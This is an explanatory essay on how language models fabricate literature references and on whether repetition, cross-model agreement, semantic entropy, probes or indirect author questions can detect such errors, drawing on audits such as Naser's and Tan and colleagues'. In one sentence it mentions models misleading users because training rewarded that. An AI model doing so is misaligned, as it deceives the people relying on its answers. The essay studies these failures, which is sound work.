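Web search can give every sample the same fabricated reference before the model writes anything. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly a 2024 conference paper on getting language models to ignore their safety rules. They couldn't find the paper at the conference or anywhere else, but at least one real paper cites it. They also found a real report whose record in two databases omits the first author. A wrong identifier for that report has spread to hundreds of citations.

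Sakai and colleagues warn that AI agents that write papers can fetch references directly from such databases. If five agents search for the same subject and receive the same bad record, they will probably all cite it. The same is probably true of models from different companies that use the same database, so their agreement would be weak evidence of what any of them learned in training.

### What each explanation predicts

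| Explanation | What should match | What should break the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest parts for a topic | Surname, year and journal more often than the full title | Asking about a neighbouring topic |
| Distortion of a real paper | A title and first author close to the real ones, with less agreement on co-authors and pages | Little, as long as the question still points to that paper |
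| A fabrication in the training text | The title and perhaps arbitrary details such as page numbers | Using a model trained before the fabrication appeared |
| A prompt with few plausible answers | Titles that reuse the prompt's words, even across models | Rewording the prompt |
| Temperature 0 | Nearly every word, in correct and invented answers alike | Raising the temperature |
| Narrowing by later training | The meaning of the title more often than its exact wording | Using the base version of the same model |
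| Web search | The whole record, even across models from different companies | Switching search off |

These explanations can combine in one reference. In Cabanac's case, the model probably produced the title by partly recalling his preprint, but it may have guessed *Nature* as a likely journal because it had none to recall. If so, further samples would keep giving a title like his but would sometimes name a different journal.

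## Ten models asked three times for references

Invented references sometimes recur, but real ones recur far more often. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit by M. Z. Naser of Clemson University, measures the difference. Naser asked ten models for references on 101 topics in structural engineering, biomedicine, climate science and artificial intelligence. For each topic, Naser used one prompt to request the most influential papers and another to request recent advances. Each model answered every prompt three times without web search. Naser told the models to list at least eight papers and cite only those they were confident existed.

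The answers contained 69,557 references. Naser's software looked for each one in three databases (Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and found a match for 58.3%. Titles that a model gave in only one of its three runs matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles it gave in two or three runs.

### How much is a repeat worth?

The odds of a match are 0.40 (0.286/0.714) for unrepeated titles and 8.0 (0.889/0.111), or 20 times as high, for repeated ones.

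The librarian shouldn't multiply her odds by 20, though, because that figure compares titles that came back with titles that didn't, and after one answer she doesn't know whether hers will. If her question were like Naser's, she would start from the overall match rate of 58.3%, or odds of 1.4. Getting the title again in at least one of two further runs would raise the odds to 8.0, a factor of 5.7, and not getting it in either would lower them to 0.40, a factor of 3.5.

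The factor of 5.7 depends on how often matched and unmatched references recur. If repeated titles have the same match rate whether we count titles or references, Naser's percentages imply that about half of the references had titles that recurred. On that assumption, about 75% of the matched references recurred, but only 13% of the unmatched ones did.

The same repeat leads to different conclusions when the starting rate is different:

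| Real references among single answers | If the title recurs | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 7% |
| 40% | 79% | 16% |
| 58% (Naser's average) | 89% | 29% |
| 80% | 96% | 53% |

Half of Naser's prompts were requests for influential papers, which models reproduce most reliably. The librarian asked about lighthouse logbooks and fog, so one of the upper rows probably fits her question better. Even those rows rest on the optimistic assumption that real works on her subject recur as often as those on Naser's topics.

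Naser's software found no match in the databases for about one in nine repeated titles. Someone who cited 90 repeated titles from these models without checking them would have about ten unmatched references.

### When several models give the same title

Naser also compared different models' answers to the same prompt. Titles from only one model matched a real work 16.5% of the time, and titles from three or more matched 95.6% of the time. The odds rise from 0.20 to 21.7, about 110-fold. Most of that increase comes from the second model:

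| Models that gave the title | Matched a real work | Odds | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16.5% | 0.20 | |
| Two | 87.4% | 6.9 | 35-fold |
| Three | 91.8% | 11.2 | 1.6-fold |
| Four | 92.1% | 11.7 | 1.04-fold |
| Five or more | 97% | 32 | 2.8-fold |

Lewis's argument requires the models to be equally reliable and independent. If they were, and all titles were equally easy to produce, each additional model would multiply the odds of a match by the same factor. The second model multiplies them by 35, so titles from three models should match 99.6% of the time. Only 91.8% do, so some of the unmatched titles must be ones that several models tend to give. These could be inventions the models share or real works the databases lack.

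Some of the models are also closely related. Naser measured the overlap between two models as the number of titles they share divided by the number of distinct titles they produce together. The overlap was between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs, but 0.31 for Meta's two Llama 4 models and 0.54 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. If two models each gave 100 titles, an overlap of 0.20 would mean that they shared 33, and 0.54 would mean 70. When GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano agree, Naser counts them as two models, although they probably learned from much of the same text.

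GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano were also the two most accurate of the ten, with 89% and 77% of their references matched. Accurate models overlap partly because they recall the same real papers, so a high overlap doesn't prove that they share mistakes. Because these two overlap so much, they probably contribute heavily to the 87.4% match rate for titles from two models, so agreement between two less accurate models may deserve less confidence.

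### Is it the titles or the models?

Pooling ten models can also make repetition look more informative than it is. Suppose one model gives 90% real references and repeats 80% of its titles, while another gives 40% real references and repeats 20%, and each repeats its real and invented titles at the same rate. If they produce equally many references, 80% of the repeated references will be real, compared with 50% of the unrepeated ones. The odds of being real are four times higher for repeated references, but only because a repeated title is more likely to come from the more accurate model.

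The match rates in Naser's audit ranged from 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for GPT-5-mini, so this could account for part of the twentyfold difference. The stability scores that Xu and colleagues calculated avoid the problem because they compare each model's real references with its own fabricated ones. In all 13 models, the real ones were more stable. Average scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.58 for real references and from 0.007 to 0.23 for fabricated ones. These six models show the pattern:

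| Model | References fabricated | Stability of real references | Stability of fabricated references |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14% | 0.577 | 0.226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 0.571 | 0.181 |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 0.512 | 0.040 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80% | 0.380 | 0.035 |
| Phi-4 | 87% | 0.191 | 0.007 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 95% | 0.348 | 0.024 |

A score of 0.5 means that each distinct title appeared twice on average, and a score of 0.04 means that hardly any appeared more than once. The highest possible score was below 1, as with the librarian's five titles. Xu and colleagues asked for 120 references in each setting, as twelve lists of ten, six lists of twenty or four lists of thirty. A model that gave the same list every time would have scored 0.92, 0.83 or 0.75, respectively.

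DeepSeek gave more real references than fabricated ones, which could by itself produce much the same gap in its scores even if it repeated both kinds of title equally readily. In a typical setting, about 103 of its 120 references were real and 17 were fabricated, and a larger set has more chances to contain repeats. If DeepSeek had picked every real title at random from a pool of 50 and every fabricated one from another pool of 50, the expected scores would be about 0.58 for real titles and 0.15 for fabricated ones.

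GPT-5 allows a fairer comparison because it produced almost equal numbers of real and fabricated references. Its real titles scored 0.512 and its fabricated ones 0.040, so unequal numbers of references can't explain the difference.

The prompt might explain a little of it. Xu and colleagues named a representative paper in each research area and asked for references related to it, so a model could repeat that paper in every answer without remembering it. They attribute the most frequent titles to strong memory, which is plausible for famous papers such as Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication". But the most frequent real title in programming languages belonged to a specialised paper on a system called Dato, and in human–computer interaction it belonged to one on a system called AttenTrack. These look more like sample papers from the prompts than classics.

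If GPT-5 had repeated only the named paper and given a new real title everywhere else, its real references would have scored at most about 0.19, so the prompt can't account for its score of 0.512. The prompt could account for most of Hunyuan's score, because only about six of Hunyuan's references in a typical setting were real.

The four models that fabricated least (DeepSeek, GLM-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max) had the four highest stability scores for fabricated references, between 0.175 and 0.226. No other model scored above 0.1. These four repeated their fabrications more, even though having fewer of them should have lowered their scores. This may be partly because the checks missed some real works, which would make up a larger share of an accurate model's supposed fabrications. Xu and colleagues examined 400 references that their software had called invalid and found that eight were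 valid.

### Were the unmatched titles really invented?

Naser's software gave each reference a score from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the closest database record, and counted it as real at 80 or above. Naser sorted the other 29,028 references, all of which the audit calls hallucinated, into four groups:

| Similarity score | Naser's label | Share of unmatched references |
|---|---|---|
| 65–79 | Probable real | 58.3% |
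| 50–64 | Near miss | 31% |
| 30–49 | Distant chimera | 4.7% |
| Below 30 | Fabrication | 6.0% |

The largest group, 58.3% of the unmatched references, consists of those Naser considers likely to be real papers that narrowly missed the threshold. (The overall match rate is also 58.3%, by coincidence.) Lowering the threshold to 65 would reduce the share of unmatched references from 42% to 17% and move Kimi K2.5 from sixth place to last in the model ranking.

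A separate automated check of 75 references from the hallucinated group found that only eight were real, but it should have found about 44 if 58% were real. If most of these references had been real, repetition would be better evidence than it appears, because many of the repeated titles without a match would be real works.

Another test supports the lower figure. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* also has a middle category for references that partly match a database record. When its researchers looked up 35 of these by hand, 16 were fabricated, 15 remained uncertain and four clearly existed. A similarity score between 65 and 79 often means that an invented title contains the usual words of its field. Naser's "probable real" label is therefore too generous, although the group may include many distorted references to real papers.

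Eight of the 75 unmatched references in the sample, or 11%, were real. Suppose the same share of all unmatched references is real. Titles with no match make up 11% of all repeated titles. If the real ones recur as often as other unmatched references, about 10% of all repeated titles are invented. If they recur as often as matched references, about 4% are. The truth is probably in between, because works missing from the databases tend to be obscure. Neither figure is precise, because the sample contained only eight real references.

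Naser's comparison of exact titles also misses inventions that recur in slightly different words. Suppose a model gives the same invented article in all three runs but has ten equally likely ways of wording the title. All three titles will differ 72% of the time, and the comparison will then find no repetition. A real paper that the model remembers well usually comes back with the same title, since only one wording is correct.

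Part of the twentyfold difference may therefore reflect more consistent wording of real titles rather than more distinct inventions. This doesn't undermine the 88.9% for someone who also requires exact matches, but anyone who counts "Fog and the Keeper's Log" and "Fog in the Keeper's Logbook" as agreement can't rely on it, because a looser rule accepts more inventions.

### Agreement favours famous works

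The databases and the models may also have the same gaps. A little-known paper from a small journal is less likely to be in Crossref or OpenAlex, and a model is less likely to repeat it. Some of the titles that were neither repeated nor matched could therefore be real works, which would make the link between repetition and existence look stronger than it is.

The references that matched were mostly to well-known papers. Their median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,132 depending on the model, while typical papers in these fields have between 50 and 100. Between 77% and 92% of them were free to read online, compared with a little over half of all literature. The high citation counts fit Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 recalls highly cited papers more accurately.

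Xu and colleagues found that 28% of the references dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Many of the 2025 papers appeared after the models had finished training, so the models could hardly have agreed on them.

If the librarian kept only the titles that recurred, and her results resembled Naser's, she would lose about a quarter of the real works the model gave her. Those would probably be the less famous works, which a literature search is supposed to find. Researchers who rely on models may already be losing such works. Zhao and colleagues found that even the real references in papers with fabricated ones tended to credit more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in otherwise similar papers did.

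Models can also prefer the same papers when they don't have to recall them from memory. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic random selections of 30 real papers about training small models to imitate large ones. Each model could cite at most ten. The researchers kept the papers' titles and abstracts but replaced the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts.

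Each model gave between 23% and 30% of its citations to the twelve papers it cited most, out of 120, compared with 16% if it had chosen at random. The models also largely favoured the same papers, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies. When other models rewrote the titles and abstracts, GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed, so it was responding to the papers' content rather than their exact wording, though it may still have recognised some of them.

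Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no detectable shared preference. But one of them did most of the work, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much experts agree.

These results make agreement weak evidence that a paper is the best one to cite. Three models from three companies may give the same title because they favour the same kind of paper, and Alemohammad and colleagues found that even the best mixture of models kept more than half of the excess concentration. The results don't weaken agreement as evidence that a paper exists, because every paper in the experiment was real.

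### Do the figures hold for current models?

Naser left out the largest models available at the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, and models built specifically for reasoning. Newer models still fabricate references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked models to supply it from memory. Across all 26 models, 55% of the responses were fabricated, compared with 35% among the five models released in 2026.

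Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10%, but it refused to give a reference in 52% of its responses. It fabricated 21% of the references it did give. Refusals make agreement harder to interpret. If five runs produce three identical titles and two refusals, someone who looks only at the titles will see perfect agreement.

The biomedical test also shows that a reference can match a real paper's title and still list the wrong authors. Among references that named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list was right only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, the models had usually still got the first author right, as in Niimi's experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers almost equally often, but Opus got the authors right in 79% of those references and Sonnet in only 29%.

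Web search reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with access to real search results still fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. Xu and colleagues switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning together and found no consistent benefit. GPT-5's fabrication rate rose from 43% to 59%. They controlled these settings through another company's service, so the result may not apply to the search built into ChatGPT.

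The biomedical test ran its prompts repeatedly but didn't compare repeated titles with unrepeated ones, so it can't show whether Naser's factor of 5.7 still holds. There is reason to expect a lower factor, since in tests by Xu and colleagues, the more accurate models repeated more of their invented references. For example, if a model gives real references 90% of the time and repeats 80% of its real titles and 40% of its invented ones, a repeated title is real about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for all its titles. Repetition only doubles the odds that a title is real, and most of the confidence comes from the model's general accuracy.

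## Wrong answers that survive resampling

Many detectors of language-model errors rely on a link between repetition and accuracy like the one Naser found. They sample several answers to one question and treat variation as a sign that the answers may be wrong.

Exact wording is a poor measure of variation, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which measures variation in meaning instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it on a larger scale. The method has three steps:

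1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. GPT-3.5 made these judgments.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

If P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The standard version calculates P(c) from the probabilities the model gives to the answers in each group. If those are unavailable, the share of samples in each group works about as well.

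One of the questions asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model may sometimes answer G12D. Suppose that six of ten samples give G12C in various wordings, three give G12D and one names another protein. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Entropy based on meaning would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten meant different things. Entropy based on exact text would also be 2.30 if all ten were worded differently, even though six of them agree.

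Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact text and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer is true. Some of its mistakes came from how it grouped answers. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged them.

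### Errors outside its reach

Semantic entropy is a test for what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They say it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". Samples can agree on something false if the model learned a common misconception from its training text, reasons badly in the same way every time, or misleads users because training rewarded it for doing so.

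Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They gave trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ) to nine models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature 0 and fifteen more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all fifteen samples had the same meaning.

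In one example, a model kept naming aluminium as the lightest of the widely used structural metals. The correct answer is magnesium, and Tan and colleagues found the same mistake in blogs and articles. In another example, a model kept answering "new moon" for the phase when the Earth is between the moon and the sun, which is a full moon. The researchers did not have the training data, so they could only suggest where these errors came from.

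These are their counts for TriviaQA. The model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
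| Qwen 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors stay level or increase with model size, while other errors decline. This slightly overstates the trend in these counts, which rise sharply from the smallest models and then fall a little. However, the share of errors that are self-consistent rises with each increase in model size in both families.

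The low temperature inflates all the counts. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1. Fifteen samples would all be wrong 3.5% of the time. Temperature 0.5 raises that probability to 0.94, and all fifteen would be wrong 40% of the time. *HACK* (2025) likewise found more high-certainty errors in Mistral models at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1.

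### Four kinds of detector

Tan and colleagues then tested four ways of detecting errors. One averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, another asks the model whether its answer is true, and semantic entropy is the third. The last is a probe, a small neural network that learns to predict errors from the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. These are the average AUROC scores across four models and both sets of questions:

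| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The failure of semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. A self-consistent error has no spread in meaning, so its entropy is zero and no correct answer can score lower. At best the detector ties, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, and it does worse whenever a correct answer varies. (Two of the eight scores are slightly above 0.5, presumably because the entropy came from a different set of samples.)

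The other results are more informative, because the definition doesn't require those detectors to fail. The probes lost accuracy but stayed well above chance, so the hidden states contain some evidence of error that the repeated answers don't. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where semantic entropy scored 0.58 and probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

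References may be a particularly bad case. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that its entropy signal "inverts on citation queries" and recommends looking citations up instead. This is hard to reconcile with Naser's finding that real titles recur more often than invented ones. The two may measure different things, since a model can assign high probability to each token in a conventional-looking reference and still produce a different reference next time.

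### What a second model adds

Tan and colleagues improved the probe by adding a second model. This model takes the question and the first model's answer as input, and another probe predicts errors from the second model's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. For self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different sets.

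The improvement could come from the second model's different mistakes or from its greater knowledge. An earlier version of the paper by Tan and colleagues reports results that help separate these explanations. For Qwen 7B's answers to science questions, the original probe scored 0.825. When the second model was the larger Qwen 72B, the best weighting gave no weight to Qwen 7B's own states, which suggests that the improvement came from greater knowledge. But Llama 3B, a smaller model, scored only 0.813 by itself and still raised the combined score to 0.845, so it must have supplied evidence that Qwen 7B's states lacked.

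A simpler method, which needs no training, measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), this method averaged 0.73 on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. But when Llama 8B checked Qwen 7B's trivia answers without supporting text, the method scored only 0.75, compared with 0.82 for Qwen's own entropy.

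### Why the share rises as models improve

Larger models correct more of the errors that vary between samples than of the errors that repeat. On TriviaQA, Llama 70B made 54% fewer varying errors than Llama 8B but only 21% fewer self-consistent ones, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. A plausible reason is that a model whose answers vary often gives the right one some of the time, so a modest improvement can make it the most common answer, while a misconception that the model repeats every time takes a larger improvement to correct.

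This doesn't explain what happened among the smallest models. From Llama 1B to Llama 8B, total errors fell by 8% while self-consistent errors more than quadrupled. A model with weak preferences rarely gives the same answer sixteen times, whether it is right or wrong. As its preferences strengthen, it can start to repeat a single wrong answer to some questions where its wrong guesses used to vary.

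Reasoning before answering is one known cause of matching wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers from Qwen3 8B matched, from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made errors rarer, reducing the share of problems that a model got right less than half the time from 37% to 14% on average. The remaining errors might have matched more often because they came from more misleading problems. But among problems that a model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons, by a median of 0.12.

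A unanimous answer from a better model can be more reliable even when more of that model's errors are self-consistent. Suppose a small model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, 250 of them unanimously, and makes 50 self-consistent errors. A larger model answers 750 correctly, 600 of them unanimously, and makes 75 self-consistent errors. The self-consistent share of errors rises from 10% to 30%, but the share of unanimous answers that are wrong falls from 17% to 11%.

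Tan and colleagues don't report how many correct answers were unanimous, so their counts don't show whether reliability rose or fell. Ding found no simple trend with model size. When at least 80% of samples agreed on a science question, GPT-4.1 mini was wrong 36% of the time and the larger GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller test of three Claude models, the figures were 43% for Haiku, 20% for Sonnet and 36% for Opus, the largest.

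*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, after adjusting for medical knowledge, more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept didn't predict vulnerability on that concept. High consistency may therefore be a useful warning when choosing a model but not much help in judging a particular answer.

### Is a different model an independent witness?

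A different model might expose a self-consistent error that more samples from the same model can't. Tan and colleagues found that these errors often don't carry over to another model. For the questions on which Qwen 7B made a self-consistent error, they counted how often another model made the same error in all of its own samples. On TriviaQA, the overlap ranged from 5% with Llama 70B to 14% with Qwen 72B. On SciQ, it ranged from 13% to 29%.

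Given these figures, agreement from a second model is useful evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose that when Qwen 7B's unanimous answer is correct, the other model also gives it unanimously 70% of the time. With an overlap of 14%, a match between the models multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 5 (0.70/0.14). With an overlap of 29%, it multiplies them by only 2.4.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, seem to have found that different models often make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question,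 the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Errors matched more often between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

Tan and colleagues measured overlap as a share of all of Qwen 7B's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model answered correctly. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. In a hypothetical example, model A repeats a wrong answer on each of 100 questions. Model B answers 50 correctly and gives A's wrong answer to 30 of the other 50, repeating it in all its samples for 15 of those 30. The overlap is 15 of 100 (15%) by Tan and colleagues' measure and 30 of 50 (60%) by Kim and colleagues'.

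The TriviaQA questions also differ in having no answer options, so two models would rarely give the same wrong answer by luck. Even a 5% overlap is probably far above chance.

### What counts as chance?

Random guessing is too low a baseline for agreement on multiple-choice questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of wrong answers go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the last, two models that err independently will pick the same wrong answer 54% of the time, which is close to the 60% on Helm. Tieman and Markou (2026) set a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they estimated the expected match rate from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers matched on the same questions.

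Tieman and Markou measured how similar two models are by compressing together their answers to unrelated prompts, since similar texts compress better together than different ones. More similar pairs shared more wrong answers on all ten sets of questions, though the correlation was modest (about 0.2). When five dissimilar models decided by majority vote, they gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable teams.

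Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option in 50% to 71% of cases, compared with an expected 27% to 38% after allowing for each model's preference for particular option letters. There were only 12 to 15 such questions for each Claude model, and the difference for Opus could be chance. Ding also noticed that a few questions seemed ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key. Such questions could partly explain why Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among accurate models, because when the key is wrong, models that all choose the right answer are marked as making the same mistake.

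Someone can decide whether to trust matching answers without knowing why the models share an error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which one.

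### Does it help to choose a model from another company?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of those claims. Gorbett and colleagues, using one type of probe, measured an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family. At that correlation, both models would accept 9.8%. Replacing one with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, their average across families, and the joint acceptance rate to 8.2%. But if the new model accepts 23% of false claims, the joint rate falls only to 9.0%, about half the reduction.

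Across fifteen models, the rate of shared errors on one type of probe was 9.8% within model families and 8.9% across them. On another type, the rate was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). A second model's accuracy therefore matters more than whether it comes from another company.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of their shared errors. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were as consistent as those of a model that knew the truth.

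### Agreeing about things that don't exist

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to shared fabrication. The researchers had 13 models invent concepts and write multiple-choice questions about them, marking one of the four options as correct. One question asks which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the sacred texts of the Zorban faith. Nobody can know the answer, but when models answered one another's questions, they chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. When the model writing the question had first written a paragraph about its concept, the figure rose to 86%, even though the other models never saw the paragraph. Both figures exclude refusals.

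Part of this comes from a clue in the format. For most models, the marked option was the longest in over half of the questions that followed a paragraph. Always choosing the longest option would beat chance but fall well short of 86%. Three AI researchers guessed at 340 of the questions and did much worse than the models. Most models from before ChatGPT scored close to chance, even one with 20 billion parameters. Two recent models did well even without training to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues suspect the ability comes from the text recent models were trained on.

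The models only had to pick the most plausible of four options, which is easier than inventing the same thing unprompted. The models that Spracklen and colleagues tested had to produce package names themselves, and mostly invented different ones. But a model writing a reference also chooses plausible words at every step. If the librarian shows a second model the title "Fog and the Keeper's Log" and asks whether it is real, that model may accept it for the same reason that the first model produced it.

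### The same question in other words

Someone with access to only one model can still vary the prompt. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) did this with 16 models and eight sets of factual questions. On Med-HALT, a medical question set, they shuffled the answer options. Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% right however they ordered the options, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Yet its answer changed at least once on 61% of the questions, so different orderings produced errors on different questions.

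One question concerns the treatment of a pregnant woman tested for Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the options were reordered. The instruction-tuned version chose tetracycline every time, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. A single-prompt test would count these as the same error, but checking for inconsistency would reveal only the base version's error.

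Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across prompts, as one would expect of common misconceptions, while many more of those on Med-HALT did not. This difference may partly reflect the method, because Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options for Med-HALT but only the order of the worked examples in the prompt for TruthfulQA. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 science questions, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same content on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Part of the agreement in Ding's main results therefore came from the position of the options. A request for a reference has no options to shuffle, so these rates don't apply to invented titles.

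Ganesh and colleagues also argue that common detectors measure consistency rather than correctness. On TruthfulQA, none of the four they tested gave significantly different average scores to correct and incorrect answers, but all four distinguished answers that survived a change of prompt from those that didn't. On each of the other two datasets they analysed in detail, three of the four did separate correct from incorrect answers. The claim therefore holds for misconceptions such as those TruthfulQA tests, but is too strong as a general rule.

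*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly separates questions that a model gets wrong in every wording from those it gets right in at least one. (It uses "confabulation" for the persistent errors, almost the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues' usage.) One correct answer is easy to get by chance, however. A model that guesses among four options would be right at least once in ten wordings 94% of the time. A lucky guess is much less likely on an open question such as the librarian's, where it matters more whether the model keeps giving the same title.

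Giving the model documents to consult can correct a persistent error or just hide it. When Ganesh and colleagues added a Wikipedia search, more answers became reliably correct, but many persistent errors became inconsistent ones because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents. If the librarian rewords her request with web search on and gets a new title, the change may therefore come from the search results, and she may learn little from it about how strongly the model favoured the old one.

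## Asking a model who wrote the book it invented

A model that repeats a title in every run may still give different answers about everything else. Agrawal and colleagues built a test on this in 2023. After a model produced a title, they gave it only that title in new sessions and asked who the authors were. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. Witnesses who have made up a suspect can all say yes when asked whether he had a gun, but they will probably name different objects if asked what he was holding.

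Agrawal and colleagues tested six models: GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model listed five "existing references" on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. The researchers searched the web for each exact title and classed it as invented if they found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with at least 99 of the labels. GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles, and Llama 2 13B, the worst of the six, invented 77%.

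They then compared two kinds of question:

- A direct question asks whether the title exists. There were three versions. One asked outright, one mentioned that a language model had produced the title, and one also showed other titles for comparison. The model answered each version ten times, and the score was the share of answers containing "yes".
- An indirect question asks for the authors, in three separate sessions. The same model then estimated the overlap between each pair of author lists, and the score was the average. A reply that wasn't a list of authors counted as no overlap.

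If every answer names a single author, the expected indirect score is the probability that two independent answers about the same title name the same author (the collision probability). If one author has a probability of 0.9, the expected score is at least 0.81.

For GPT-4, the indirect question had an AUROC of 0.88, and the best direct question had 0.89. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the indirect question did better than all three direct ones. Averaging the direct and indirect scores worked best for every model, but no method worked well for the smallest models. The study's workshop abstract describes the checks as "partially reliable indicators".

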